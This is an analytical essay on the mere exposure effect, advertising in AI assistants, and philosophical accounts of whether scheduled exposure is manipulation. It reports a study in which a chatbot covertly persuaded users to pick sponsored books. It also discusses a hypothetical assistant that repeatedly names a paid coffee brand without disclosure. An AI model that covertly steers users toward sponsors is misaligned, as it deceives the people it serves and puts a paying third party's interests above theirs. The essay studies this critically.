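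OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* lists the figures reported to advertisers, which include showings, clicks, spending and conversions such as purchases, but no measure of liking. Advertisers can bid for showings instead of clicks, so a company could pay to repeat an ad whether or not anyone clicks on it. OpenAI is also exploring experiments that compare sales between regions, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). These could show whether ads increase sales, but not whether people like the brand more. None of these sources shows that OpenAI schedules ads to make people like a brand.

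Chatbots can also repeat brand names without anybody paying for it. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), researchers gave three language models lists of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name, with one real name and nine invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. If they had treated the brands equally, they would have recommended it in about 67. Differences in price or quality might weaken this preference in practice. If it persists, people who shop through chatbots will keep seeing the same famous names, and a new brand may never get the early exposures that have the most effect.

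### Placement and persuasion

A company that wants to sell something through an AI assistant can use persuasion, which is a much stronger tool than exposure. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers use either a search page or a chatbot to choose an ebook to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

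| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page put them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Chatbot persuaded people while hiding its aim | 40.7% |

When the chat showed sponsored books first, people chose them slightly more often than their share of the books would predict, but not reliably more often than on the search page. Persuasion more than doubled the sponsored books' share of choices. Only 22 per cent of people in the main persuasion group said they had noticed any bias.

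Everyone chose in a single session, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of repetition. The results suggest that a company with a persuasive chatbot would gain little by relying on exposure alone. In September 2026, OpenAI began testing something closer to a conversation with a salesperson. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which people can talk to after clicking an ad.

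A recommender's prediction can change how much people like a song. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) played ten-second song excerpts to 30 listeners after giving them a recommender's prediction of whether they would like each one. A prediction of "like" raised ratings of songs they disliked by 0.55 points on a nine-point scale, and a prediction of "dislike" lowered ratings of songs they liked by 0.78 points. When a music app presents a song as a good match, any extra liking may come from that label, so the song's later popularity is weak evidence that exposure alone creates liking.

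### Keeping people wrong about their own tastes

A company could also use exposure to keep someone buying a product without making them enjoy it more. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it*, show how with a mathematical model of a consumer who has to discover her own tastes by trying things. Her tastes never change, but a firm decides which goods she tries together. Her enjoyment of each bundle is

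enjoyment = baseline + x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + chance,

where x is the amount of each good in the bundle and β is how much she really enjoys that good. She estimates every β from all her past experiences, using least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data.

In an invented example with no baseline or chance, a consumer eats snack boxes of nuts and dried mango. Her true enjoyment is 2 for the nuts and 6 for the mango, but she believes it is 5 and 3. She expects 8 from each box and gets 8, so she goes on overrating the nuts however many boxes she eats. If she ate the nuts on their own, she would get 2 instead of the 5 she expected and correct her mistake.

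A bundle can even make the mistake worse. If her true enjoyment of the mango is 8, she gets 10 points of enjoyment from the box instead of the expected 8, and she can't tell which snack caused the difference. If she splits the extra 2 points equally, her estimate for the nuts rises from 5 to 6, further from the true value.

To design such bundles, the firm has to know both her true tastes and her mistaken beliefs. An assistant that records what people expect and how satisfied they are afterwards could learn more about both than a shop can. Even without that knowledge, a firm can slow her learning by repeating combinations she has often had. Suppose she has eaten nuts and mango together nine times and each of them alone once. The table uses the model's formula to show how uncertain her estimates are after one more snack. The unit is the variance of the chance term, and lower numbers mean she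 knows her tastes better.

| Next snack | Uncertainty about nuts | Uncertainty about mango |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| Both together again | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| Nuts alone | 0.345 | 0.379 |

She learns almost nothing from another box. Eating nuts alone tells her about both snacks, because she can then better judge how much of her past enjoyment came from the mango. Della Lena and colleagues conclude that recommenders that favour already popular combinations slow people's discovery of their own tastes, and that unusual combinations speed it up.

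Unlike real people, the consumer in the model remembers everything and calculates perfectly. The model also assumes that tastes are fixed, so it can't show that exposure leaves them unchanged. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) assumes instead that tastes drift towards whatever a system recommends, so it can't show that recommendations cause this drift.

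An experiment could help tell the two apart by letting people try the product by itself several times. People who were only mistaken should soon like it less, while those who had really come to like it should keep enjoying it, at least until they get bored.

### Artificial users are a poor substitute

Some researchers test recommenders on language models that simulate users, because this is cheaper than recruiting people. In *SimUSER*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) created 1,000 simulated users with invented personalities and memories, and used them to study the exposure effect, among other things. These simulated users predicted real people's ratings of films, books and games better than earlier methods did, but that doesn't show that they respond to repetition as people do.

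Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested whether repetition changes how language models rate statements. They had four models act as social media users and scroll through five feeds of four posts each, with one statement appearing in every feed. The models then rated the repeated statement and three new ones for truth, importance, sentiment or interest. Across 336,000 ratings, each model responded differently.

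| Model | Effect of repetition on its ratings |
|---|---|
| Gemma | Raised truth in particular |
| Qwen | Raised ratings across the board |
| Llama | Raised truth slightly but lowered other ratings |
| GPT-5-nano | No effect on truth, and slightly more sceptical of repeated posts |

A researcher could therefore get almost any answer about the effect of repetition by choosing a different model. To pick the model that behaves most like people, the researcher would already need to know how people respond to repetition, so these simulations deserve little weight until experiments with people have shown that.

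### What a trial of scheduled exposure would need

Several trials in 2026 followed people through repeated conversations with AI. They varied what the AI was like or what it said, but did not vary the schedule of conversations.

In *Tailored to you* (2026), people found a chatbot more useful and felt closer to it over successive sessions, whether or not it was personalised. But Kirk's participants felt less understood over time, so repeated contact doesn't reliably make people feel closer to a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared flattering, challenging and neutral chatbots over 12 sessions with 1,400 Americans. Unlike Kirk's trial, it also had a randomly assigned group with no AI, but its chatbots gave personal advice, so any difference from that group could come from the advice rather than repeated exposure. *Whale You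 Go Green?* (2026) came closest to studying shopping, because it recorded product choices before and after conversations with AI avatars. However, nobody received the products, and a software fault lost many records from the middle session.

A direct test could use an assistant that people already use every day. It would mention invented snack brands in passing, without praise, and researchers would randomize how often each brand came up and at what intervals. Some people would get a schedule that the assistant adjusted to their reactions. Others would each get a copy of someone else's adjusted schedule, with the same number of mentions and the same gaps. If the first group ended up liking the brands more, the difference would be due to fitting the schedule to the person. To find out whether the preference lasts, the researchers would need to measure liking and choice some weeks later, away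 from the assistant.

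## Is a liking acquired by exposure a person's own, and does satisfying it benefit them?

A liking that comes from repeated exposure can be as much a person's own as most of the tastes they grew up with. Whether satisfying it benefits them depends mainly on what they like. A contented smoker's craving may be entirely his own, but satisfying it can still harm him. A child may benefit from a taste for vegetables even though she had no say in acquiring it.

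Three imagined people have each come to like something through exposure. A girl who refused spinach as a baby now asks for it because her father kept serving it. A man who grew up on bland food has learned to enjoy chili. A shopper picks one brand of soap because she has heard its jingle for years, although the cheaper soap beside it is just as good. Most of the relevant theories are about desires, so they apply to the desires these likings produce, such as wanting to eat spinach or buy the soap.

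### Wanting to have the desire

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the most influential account of what makes a desire someone's own, according to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014). People have desires about their desires, and on Frankfurt's account a desire is a person's own if she wants it to move her to act and has no deeper aversion to wanting that. His best-known example is an addict who hates his craving. When this man takes the drug, he can say that he is moved by "a force other than his own" (Frankfurt's 1971 essay, quoted in course notes from Pomona College).

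The chili eater passes this test if he is glad to enjoy hot food. The girl is a harder case because, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt counts children as "wantons", creatures that don't care which of their desires they act on. On this view, she can't endorse or reject her desire for spinach at three, but it may become her own at 15 if she is glad to have it.

The shopper has probably never considered whether she wants to want that soap, so on a strict reading her desire isn't her own. But neither is most people's preference for window seats or crusty bread. It seems more reasonable to count a desire as someone's own unless they would object to it if they noticed it.

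On Frankfurt's account, where a desire came from doesn't affect whether it is a person's own. This is a problem if the same process can produce both a desire and approval of it, as when an advertiser makes someone like a soap and also like being the sort of person who buys it.

### Looking back at how the desire arose

The philosopher John Christman added a person's history to the test of whether she is autonomous with respect to a desire. In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) calls this a major advance on the accounts of Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. Christman's first condition, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, is that she didn't resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Christman also required that nothing blocked her ability to reflect, and that her reflection was reasonably rational and free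 of self-deception.

When the girl pushed the spoon away as a baby, she was resisting spinach, not the growth of a taste for it. She was too young to think about how her tastes were forming, so the fairest way to apply the test is to tell her the story when she is older and see whether she objects. Few people would mind learning that their father had served them spinach eight times.

The shopper's desire fails Christman's test if she would have switched off the radio had she known what the jingle would do. Another shopper with the same liking and history might only be amused to learn this, and her desire would pass.

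A liking can also weaken when people attribute it to something else, as in Fang's second banner experiment. A shopper who traces her liking for the soap to the jingle might therefore stop liking the soap, and then she would have no liking to disown. If she keeps liking it, Christman's question still applies.

### Values implanted overnight

In 1995, Alfred Mele imagined two equally gifted philosophers. Ann works extremely hard, while Beth prefers an easier life. Their dean wants more work from Beth and has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now works all day and, when she thinks about it, wholeheartedly approves, so she passes Frankfurt's test. Yet many people feel that Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not, even though the two women now think alike.

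Christman's test gives a clear result only if we know whether to use the judgment of the old Beth, who would have resisted the change, or the new Beth, who may be grateful for it. Christman defended his approach against Mele's criticisms in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), and later reformulated the test as whether a person would feel alienated from a desire after reflecting on its history. That version seems to rely on the new Beth's judgment.

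Mele's explanation is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her mental life and left her with values she can't, in practice, get rid of. Exposure also largely bypasses deliberation, since people don't usually weigh reasons while a jingle plays. But its effects are small and usually easy to override. The shopper can still buy the cheaper soap, and she kept all her other values while her liking grew. Mere exposure experiments have changed people's ratings of words, faces and melodies, which is a much smaller change than replacing someone's ambitions.

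### Upbringing has the same problem

It is hard to explain why a liking acquired by exposure would not be a person's own if one acquired through ordinary upbringing is. Parents choose a child's food, music and language before she can object, often without giving reasons. The infants in Mennella's experiment first tasted carrot in the womb or in breast milk. If the tastes people acquire without noticing or agreeing are not their own, then neither is much of what their families pass on to them.

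Some philosophers think a desire becomes a person's own, whatever its origin, when she thinks it over and decides it is worth keeping. This view also treats the two alike, but it is very demanding, because hardly anyone has deliberated about whether to go on liking a food such as pears.

Arielli (2016) discusses a related worry, which he finds in the philosopher Kevin Melchionne's work, that people who deliberately change their tastes betray who they are. He compares this to *A Clockwork Orange*, in which conditioning makes Alex recoil from the Beethoven he used to love. But Arielli doubts that people have a "true self" with fixed tastes to betray, because personal history, education, biology and culture have already shaped what they like.

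This is a good reply to anyone who thinks exposure spoils a previously untouched taste, but it doesn't make all influences equal. Alex would reject what the doctors did to him, so his new aversion fails Christman's test, while the girl's liking for spinach probably passes. A liking acquired through secret exposure can also fail, if the person would object on finding out. Whether the person who arranged the exposure behaved badly is a separate question.

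### Pleasure and satisfied desires

According to hedonism, a person's life goes better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains. By that standard, a new liking benefits someone if it makes their life more enjoyable than it would otherwise have been. The girl has fewer miserable dinners and perhaps better health later. The chili eater enjoys meals that would once have hurt. The shopper gains only if she enjoys washing with the soap more, and liking a jingle doesn't guarantee that. If she pays an extra pound for soap she enjoys no more than the other, she loses whatever else the pound would have bought.

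On a desire-satisfaction view, people benefit from getting what they want, whether or not it gives them pleasure. The shopper then benefits from buying the soap because she wants it. But this seems to make it too easy to benefit people, because a company could keep creating easily met desires and then meeting them. In 1984 Derek Parfit illustrated the problem with an imaginary drug that gives no pleasure and does no harm, but that the user strongly craves every morning. Someone with a free lifetime supply would satisfy thousands of strong desires, yet few people would want to become addicted, even with that supply.

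Parfit's solution was to count only desires about how one's life goes as a whole. Many people would choose a life in which they enjoy more kinds of food, so the girl and the chili eater are still better off. Probably no one would choose a life because it includes a fondness for a particular soap, so satisfying that fondness would not count as a benefit.

Desires also change over time. The philosopher Richard Brandt gave the example of a six-year-old who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday but no longer wants to when he turns fifty. Exposure instead led the girl to want what she used to refuse. Anyone who holds a desire theory has to specify whether her earlier or later desires count, and someone who controls what she is exposed to can influence the later ones.

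### Brandt's test

On informed-desire views, people benefit only from getting what they would want if they knew the relevant facts. This is plausible in the soap example. If the shopper learned that the two bars were identical, she would probably stop wanting to pay more for one, though she might still choose the familiar one at the same price.

Brandt proposed a more demanding test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Knowing a fact may not be enough, since a person can know that a spider is harmless and still be terrified of it. He imagined people bringing the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without anyone praising, rewarding or pressuring them. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and called a desire rational if it would survive the process.

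The repetition matters because Brandt thought conditioning produces many desires and aversions. A child who was bitten by one dog may fear every dog, and the fear should fade if she keeps vividly recalling that most dogs are friendly. In the same way, if the soap ads always showed a beautiful beach, the shopper could picture the soap in her own bathroom until the association with the beach faded. The likings for spinach and chili should survive this kind of reflection, because spinach is nutritious and the chili eater's pleasure may even depend on knowing that the burn is harmless.

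Mere exposure is a harder case because it needn't involve any false belief or misleading association, so there may be nothing for the facts to correct. The test is also a form of repeated exposure. Kirby's students came to prefer letters they had only rehearsed in their minds, so a shopper who pictures her soap every evening might like it more by the end of the week. She would have to picture the rival soap just as often to make the test fair.

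Passing the test doesn't prove that a desire is good for someone, either. Brandt accepted that a desire counts as rational if no amount of reflection could remove it, so a taste from early childhood might pass only because it is deeply ingrained. He designed the test to identify rational desires, and preferred to measure welfare by happiness rather than by the satisfaction of desires.

### How exposure differs from sour grapes

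In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used this story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. He asked why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if a lack of options has shaped those wants. Keeping the grapes from the fox appears to do him no harm, but only because he has stopped wanting them.

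Exposure raises liking for what people meet, whereas sour grapes lowers their opinion of what they can't have. The fox can turn against the grapes without tasting them, and the shopper can come to prefer the familiar soap even though she can afford both. The two effects should also differ when more options become available. The fox should soon want the grapes again if he gets a ladder, but someone who has come to love the only radio station in her valley should go on loving it after others arrive, at least until those become familiar too.

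Even so, the two can have similar drawbacks. The radio listener's enjoyment is real, but it doesn't show that she has found the station she would like best. *Preference Discovery*, by Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, models people who learn their tastes by trying things. In the model, people's preferences eventually settle, though not necessarily on what they would like best, and they grow more pessimistic about things they haven't tried. An online experiment found the expected biases and more error than the theory suggested.

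Repeated tasting may therefore help the girl by correcting a mistake about spinach. Chapman and Gneezy (2024) distinguish this kind of discovery from acquiring a new taste. Novice skiers, for example, are often frightened and frustrated, and lessons may give them the skill to discover that they enjoy skiing. With an acquired taste, the enjoyment itself develops over time, often after initial dislike. Chili seems closer to an acquired taste, while spinach may involve some of each. The distinction doesn't matter to the hedonist, as long as the later enjoyment is real.

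### Impressionist paintings in library books

The distinction between discovering and acquiring a liking matters more if some things are better than others regardless of who likes them. In *Against the taste model*, Griffin contrasts two views of how desire relates to value. The perception model holds that people want things because they judge them valuable, while the taste model holds that things are valuable because people want them. If the perception model is right, exposure may help people notice value that was already there, or it may only make them approve of the thing.

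Cutting (2003) tested whether people prefer pictures they are likely to have seen more often. He took 66 Impressionist pictures that the painter Gustave Caillebotte had owned or painted, and paired each with a similar one by the same artist. He and an assistant estimated how often people had come across the pictures by searching the books in Cornell University's libraries, where they found them 4,232 times in 980 books. When 166 students chose the picture they preferred from each pair, they chose the one that appeared more often in books 59 per cent of the time, although they said they recognised fewer than 3 per cent of the pictures.

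Students may have preferred the more common paintings because publishers print better paintings more often and students can tell which are better. Children aged six to nine showed no such preference, choosing the more common picture 51 per cent of the time. Cutting takes this as evidence that exposure caused the students' preference, since children have seen little art, but children may also be worse at judging quality.

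He therefore changed what students saw by showing a class a few pictures at the start of 21 lectures, for about two seconds each and without comment. By the end of the course, each rarer picture had appeared four times and its more famous partner once. The 116 students who took the final test chose the more famous picture 48 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the same pairs in the first study. One of the largest changes was for Caillebotte's well-known painting of workmen scraping a floor, which was chosen 77 per cent of the time in the first study but 41 per cent after students had seen his lesser-known version more often.

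The two groups took the course in different years, and Cutting did not assign students to them at random. But if exposure had no effect, it is hard to see why the later group liked the famous pictures less. Quality alone can't explain the difference, because both groups judged the same paintings. It could still explain part of the original preference, though Cutting thinks exposure is enough.

### Does bad art get worse the more people see it?

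All of Cutting's paintings were by respected artists, so his results don't show whether people would come to like anything they saw often enough. Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013), in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, tested this with landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whom critics despise, and John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian. Over 100 students took part, according to the University of Leeds. One group saw some paintings once and others four or five times during their classes, while a control group saw none until the final ratings.

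*The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, a philosophical critique of the study, gives the average ratings on a ten-point scale.

| Painter | Control group | Group that saw paintings in class |
|---|---|---|
| Kinkade | 5.80 | 4.92 |
| Millais | 5.22 | 5.67 |

Meskin and colleagues conclude that the effect of exposure depends on artistic value. Repeated viewing may help people see what is good or bad in a painting, rather than simply making them like it more.

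That conclusion is stronger than the results support. The fall in liking for Kinkade was statistically reliable, but the rise for Millais was not, and neither was the difference between the two painters' results. Students in the control group also preferred Kinkade, the supposedly bad painter. The set included 48 Kinkades and only 12 Millaises, so students may have grown tired of Kinkade's style. Cutting, in *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, adds that one artist can't represent all bad art, and that a proper test would need at least two good and two bad artists from the same period.

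*How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) suggests using exposure as a rough test of quality, on the principle that bad art becomes less likeable with repetition. The researchers had considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan as further examples of bad art, but dropped them because the paintings grew on them. This makes the principle difficult to refute, because researchers who remove every supposedly bad artist whose work they come to like can't discover that people come to like bad art.

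### One painting or a whole style

In *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, Nanay argues that Cutting's results have limited implications for aesthetic value. Repeatedly seeing one landscape by Alfred Sisley may make people like it, but Cutting didn't test whether they would also like Sisley's other paintings. Nanay thinks exposure would challenge the idea that some art is objectively better only if it changed people's taste for whole styles or ways of composing a picture.

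Nanay suspects that exposure shapes critics' judgments. Many influential film critics watched European art films in the 1960s, and they now admire newer films with similar composition. If most critics have seen the same kind of film, they could agree about which films are good even if no film is objectively better than another. This weakens a common argument for objective value, which is that such widespread agreement would otherwise be hard to explain. Nanay doesn't claim to have disproved objective value. He also notes that exposure to art is seldom "mere", because seeing a picture in a museum or an art book already suggests that it is good.

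Liking can spread to similar things, as it did to new Chinese characters in Monahan and colleagues' experiments, but Nanay knew of no experiment that had tested this with art. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* objects that effects on single works matter too. People rank particular paintings, and if the *Mona Lisa* is popular partly because it appears everywhere, its long popularity is weaker evidence of its quality. Cutting takes no side on whether artistic value is objective. He says he doesn't know how to measure quality and that exposure is only one of several things that keep a painting famous.

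People can't easily settle the matter by examining their own reactions. Melchionne, in *A New Problem for Aesthetics*, argues that people often misunderstand their own aesthetic experience and are unreliable judges of their own taste. A visitor who loves a Monet may credit the light on the water when the real reason is that she kept seeing the painting on a calendar in her kitchen.

An experiment could help show whether early exposure creates a liking for a painting or only helps people see its merits sooner. Researchers would show one group painting A often and painting B rarely, do the reverse with another group, and then give everyone plenty of time with both. If exposure had only sped up appreciation, the two groups should end up with similar preferences. A lasting preference for the painting each group saw more often at first would suggest that exposure had created the liking.

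## Is deliberately scheduled exposure manipulation?

Scheduling what someone encounters is probably manipulation when the scheduler wants them to like something and doesn't care whether they have any reason to. By that standard, a parent who serves broccoli ten times usually isn't manipulating the child, but an AI assistant that keeps mentioning a brand for money is manipulating its user. Some philosophers would judge these cases differently because they define manipulation by what the influencer does. On their definitions, a company could manipulate someone into a taste that turns out to be good for them.

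Four imagined cases of scheduled exposure help test the definitions. A mother serves her two-year-old broccoli ten times without explaining why. A man who wishes he liked olives eats one every day. A soap company puts posters all along a commuter's route. An AI assistant brings up one coffee brand whenever its user asks about breakfast or gifts. It never praises the coffee, and the user doesn't know the coffee company pays for the mentions.

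### What counts as manipulation?

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, where a hidden message makes someone buy a drink without deliberating. If manipulation has to cut out deliberation completely, the four schedules don't count, since the commuter can still stop and compare soaps, but guilt trips don't count either. A looser definition, which includes any influence that doesn't work through reasons, covers all four schedules, including the man with his olives, but also covers wearing a suit to a job interview.

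The philosopher Robert Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, proposed that people manipulate others by trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, if it is on something that matters little to the choice. A child's liking for broccoli doesn't fall short of any of these ideals, but the coffee mentions may make people's attention fall short, because they keep drawing it to a name that has no bearing on how the coffee tastes.

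The commuter may not be making a mistake by choosing the familiar soap. If two soaps are equally good and cost the same, familiarity is as good a way to choose as any. But she makes a mistake if she pays more for the familiar one or believes without evidence that it cleans better.

Noggle argued in 1996 that whether influence is manipulative depends on whether the influencer thinks the resulting belief or desire is faulty. A soap maker who sincerely believes his soap is the best is therefore not manipulating anyone by making people want it. Other philosophers apply an objective standard, so his sincerity wouldn't excuse him. In 2025 Noggle broadened the account to include pressure that makes people act against their own better judgment. Under the broader account, a father who keeps begging an older child for one more bite until she gives in may be manipulating her, even if tasting the food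 isn't a problem in itself.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The commuter may not realise that seeing the posters makes her like the soap more, but she does know that the company wants to sell it to her. The assistant's user knows neither that the mentions affect his liking nor that somebody is paying for them, so his case fits the definition better.

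The mother's plan is also hidden from her child, who is too young to understand it, so the definition would make serving vegetables manipulative, which seems harsh. In a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser and colleagues add that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions, which could help to excuse her. The definition also fits open pressure poorly. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, yet many people would call the nagging manipulative.

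The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The man with the olives thought about his plan before he started, so it isn't manipulative by this test. The coffee mentions give the user nothing to think about. The test is hard to apply to a two-year-old, who can't yet reflect much on what she eats, and it leaves open how much reflection is enough for a choice as minor as soap. Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday idea of manipulation, but he thinks an approximate one is good enough for a legal right against its worst forms.

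Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is always careless but not always hidden. A manipulator picks a way of influencing someone without caring whether it reveals reasons for that person to think, feel or act as the manipulator wants. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because a schemer may plan very carefully. One of his examples is people sharing fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not be trying to deceive anyone, but they don't care whether the news gives readers a good reason to believe anything.

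Klenk's account deals well with scheduled exposure because it looks at why somebody chose repetition. The mother isn't manipulating her child if she keeps serving broccoli so that the child can find out what it is like. The soap company probably chose posters because they sell soap, and would have chosen something else if that sold more. But the account may count too much as manipulation, such as when a man wears a suit to an interview without caring whether it shows that he would be good at the job.

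| Account | Mother | Man with olives | Soap company | Paid assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts out deliberation | No | No | No | No |
| Tries to cause a mistake (Noggle) | No | No | If it wants people to overrate the soap | If the sponsor wants people to overrate the coffee |
| Hides the influence (Susser and colleagues) | Arguably | No | Partly | Yes |
| Engages reflection too little (Sunstein) | Hard to apply | No | Partly | Yes |
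| Is indifferent to reasons (Klenk) | Usually not | No | Usually | Yes |

The effect of mere exposure is small, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Phillips, who argued from a large body of evidence that critics greatly overestimate advertising's power over consumers. That is a good reason to worry less about the consequences. But it doesn't clear the advertiser on Noggle's account, because manipulation is an attempt, and a company can try to manipulate people and mostly fail.

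### Tasting as evidence

The best defence of the mother is that she is giving her child evidence that no argument could supply. Enjoying a food is a good reason to eat it, but nobody can tell you in words whether you will enjoy it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that a person who has never tasted durian, a strong-smelling fruit, can't work out from descriptions what tasting it will be like.

One bite may not be enough to judge a food, either. Young children are wary of new foods, so a child may spit out the first piece of broccoli because it is strange rather than because it tastes bad. Later servings are a fairer test. If the mother stopped after the first, her child would keep avoiding broccoli on poor evidence.

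A critic could reply that repetition changes how much the child likes broccoli rather than revealing it. The experiments on repeated tasting can't rule this out. Even so, once she enjoys broccoli, the pleasure is real, and she has learned that she can enjoy it. "You may like it if you keep trying it" is a prediction she can test by tasting it again.

This defence also works fairly well for music. Most of what a song offers is the experience of hearing it, so someone who has played it ten times is well placed to decide whether to play it again. The defence works less well if the song was only on in the background, because the listener may have come to like it without listening closely.

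The defence doesn't work for logos. By her tenth poster, the commuter knows the logo, but she is deciding whether to buy the soap, and she has learned nothing about how it feels on her skin. The coffee mentions have the same problem. If the coffee company sent free samples instead, it could use the defence, although a regular coffee drinker may partly be enjoying relief from caffeine withdrawal.

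Even actually tasting something only gives people evidence about the qualities they can taste. Someone who smoked a cigarette every day for a month would learn whether they enjoy it, but not what it might do to their lungs. Similarly, a parent can't justify serving sweets every day on the grounds that the child has learned how good they taste.

The evidence can also be one-sided. Suppose a music app plays one band every day and leaves out similar bands. The listener learns nothing about the others, so he can't tell whether he would like one of them better. Parents choose what to serve too, but a mother who also offers peas and carrots lets her child compare.

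A fair test must also be able to fail. The mother can accept after ten refusals that her child doesn't like broccoli, at least for now. But if a listener keeps skipping a song, an app could drop it for two weeks, bring it back and repeat this until he stops skipping it. The app would then treat every skip as a problem of timing, like a researcher who keeps collecting data until he gets the result he wants. The mother and the app differ in degree, since many parents also try again a few months later.

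### Someone has to choose what people see

A company might argue that exposure is unavoidable, so it might as well deliberately choose what people are exposed to. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and an assistant that suggests coffee has to name some brand. Defenders of nudges, which are subtle changes to how choices are presented, make a similar argument.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man going to a job interview in a crowded subway car. He is bound to bump into other passengers, so he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just before it closes. The shove isn't excused just because some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, an assistant that has to name some brand doesn't have to name the same one every time. It could vary the brands or pick the one that best fits the user's request.

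An assistant may also favour a brand without anyone planning it, as the language models did when they always recommended the real skincare brand over invented ones. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI increases the risk of unwitting manipulation. If manipulation requires an intention, such an assistant isn't manipulating anyone. Some philosophers say that it manipulates in a looser sense. Others focus on its developers, who may have taken too little care over how it influences people. This last view seems most useful in practice, because a developer can check how often an assistant names each brand, while each user sees only their own conversations.

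### When manipulation is wrong

Manipulation isn't always wrong on balance. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. If a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision, he may have done the right thing, though it would have been better to find another way. Even someone who thinks the mother is slightly manipulative could similarly excuse her, because her aim is good and a two-year-old wouldn't understand an argument about vitamins.

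Harm can make manipulation worse, but few philosophers think harm is the only thing that makes it wrong. If it were, nobody could object to being manipulated for their own good. Many say manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy or treats a person as a device to operate. Sophie Gibert rejects all of these explanations and argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. On her view, a critic of the coffee mentions would have to say which of the user's rights the mentions infringe.

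Patricia Greenspan suggests that immoral manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between two people. This fits scheduled exposure particularly well because those terms vary. Commuters expect a soap poster to favour the soap, but people who ask an assistant for advice expect it to be on their side, as they would a friend or a doctor. The same number of brand mentions could therefore be acceptable on a billboard and wrong in a conversation, even if both had the same effect on liking.

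### Do people correct for an influence they know about?

If the assistant's maker tells the user that the coffee company pays for the mentions, this removes much of the problem on the account by Susser and colleagues, as long as the user also understands that repetition may affect how much he likes the coffee. On Klenk's account, disclosure may remove none of it, because a company can label every mention as sponsored and still not care whether the mentions give anyone a reason to buy the coffee. On Noggle's account, disclosure helps to the extent that the company no longer tries to make people overrate the coffee. Experiments can test whether people still overrate it after disclosure.

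People sometimes discount a liking when they can attribute it to something else, as Fang's students did with the background music. But the music wasn't the reason they liked the banner, so the result doesn't show that people can find the right explanation for a feeling.

Vague warnings had little effect in Fang's experiment or in the research on repeated statements. In Salvi's chatbot study, even a warning combined with a "Sponsored" label reduced the share of people who chose the promoted books by only about six percentage points.

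People may also correct what they say but not how they react. That could explain why some of Van Dessel's volunteers favoured a frequent word in a reaction-time task but not reliably in their ratings, though the researchers didn't show that people were correcting themselves.

Disclosing scheduled exposure could backfire. Telling people how often they will see something can change how they evaluate it, even if they never see it, so a notice such as "You will see this brand often" might make people like the brand more. Other people might overcorrect and refuse a coffee they would have enjoyed, because nobody can tell by introspection how much of their liking comes from repetition.

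Disclosure is still useful because it lets people switch the mentions off or choose another assistant, even if it can't remove the influence on people who stay. It is much less useful when the company offers no way to stop the scheduled mentions.

### Consent

Consent matters more than disclosure in judging whether scheduled exposure is manipulation. Suppose the man with the olives asks an assistant to plan his tastings, and it suggests one olive a day with a break at weekends. The tastings may change his liking just as automatically as the posters change the commuter's. But it would be odd to say that the assistant was manipulating him, because he chose the goal and the method and can stop whenever he likes.

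Consent to scheduled exposure covers only what the person agreed to. Someone who asks an assistant for help to enjoy olives hasn't agreed to a schedule that includes only the brand that pays the assistant. Someone who accepts long terms of service without reading them hasn't really chosen a schedule either.

It also matters when a company asks for consent. Before the mentions begin, a user can compare the tastes he has with those he might acquire. After six months, he may approve of the brand partly because of the exposure, so his approval is weaker evidence that he would have agreed at the start. For a long schedule, a company could ask at the beginning and again every few weeks, and give him a simple way to stop.

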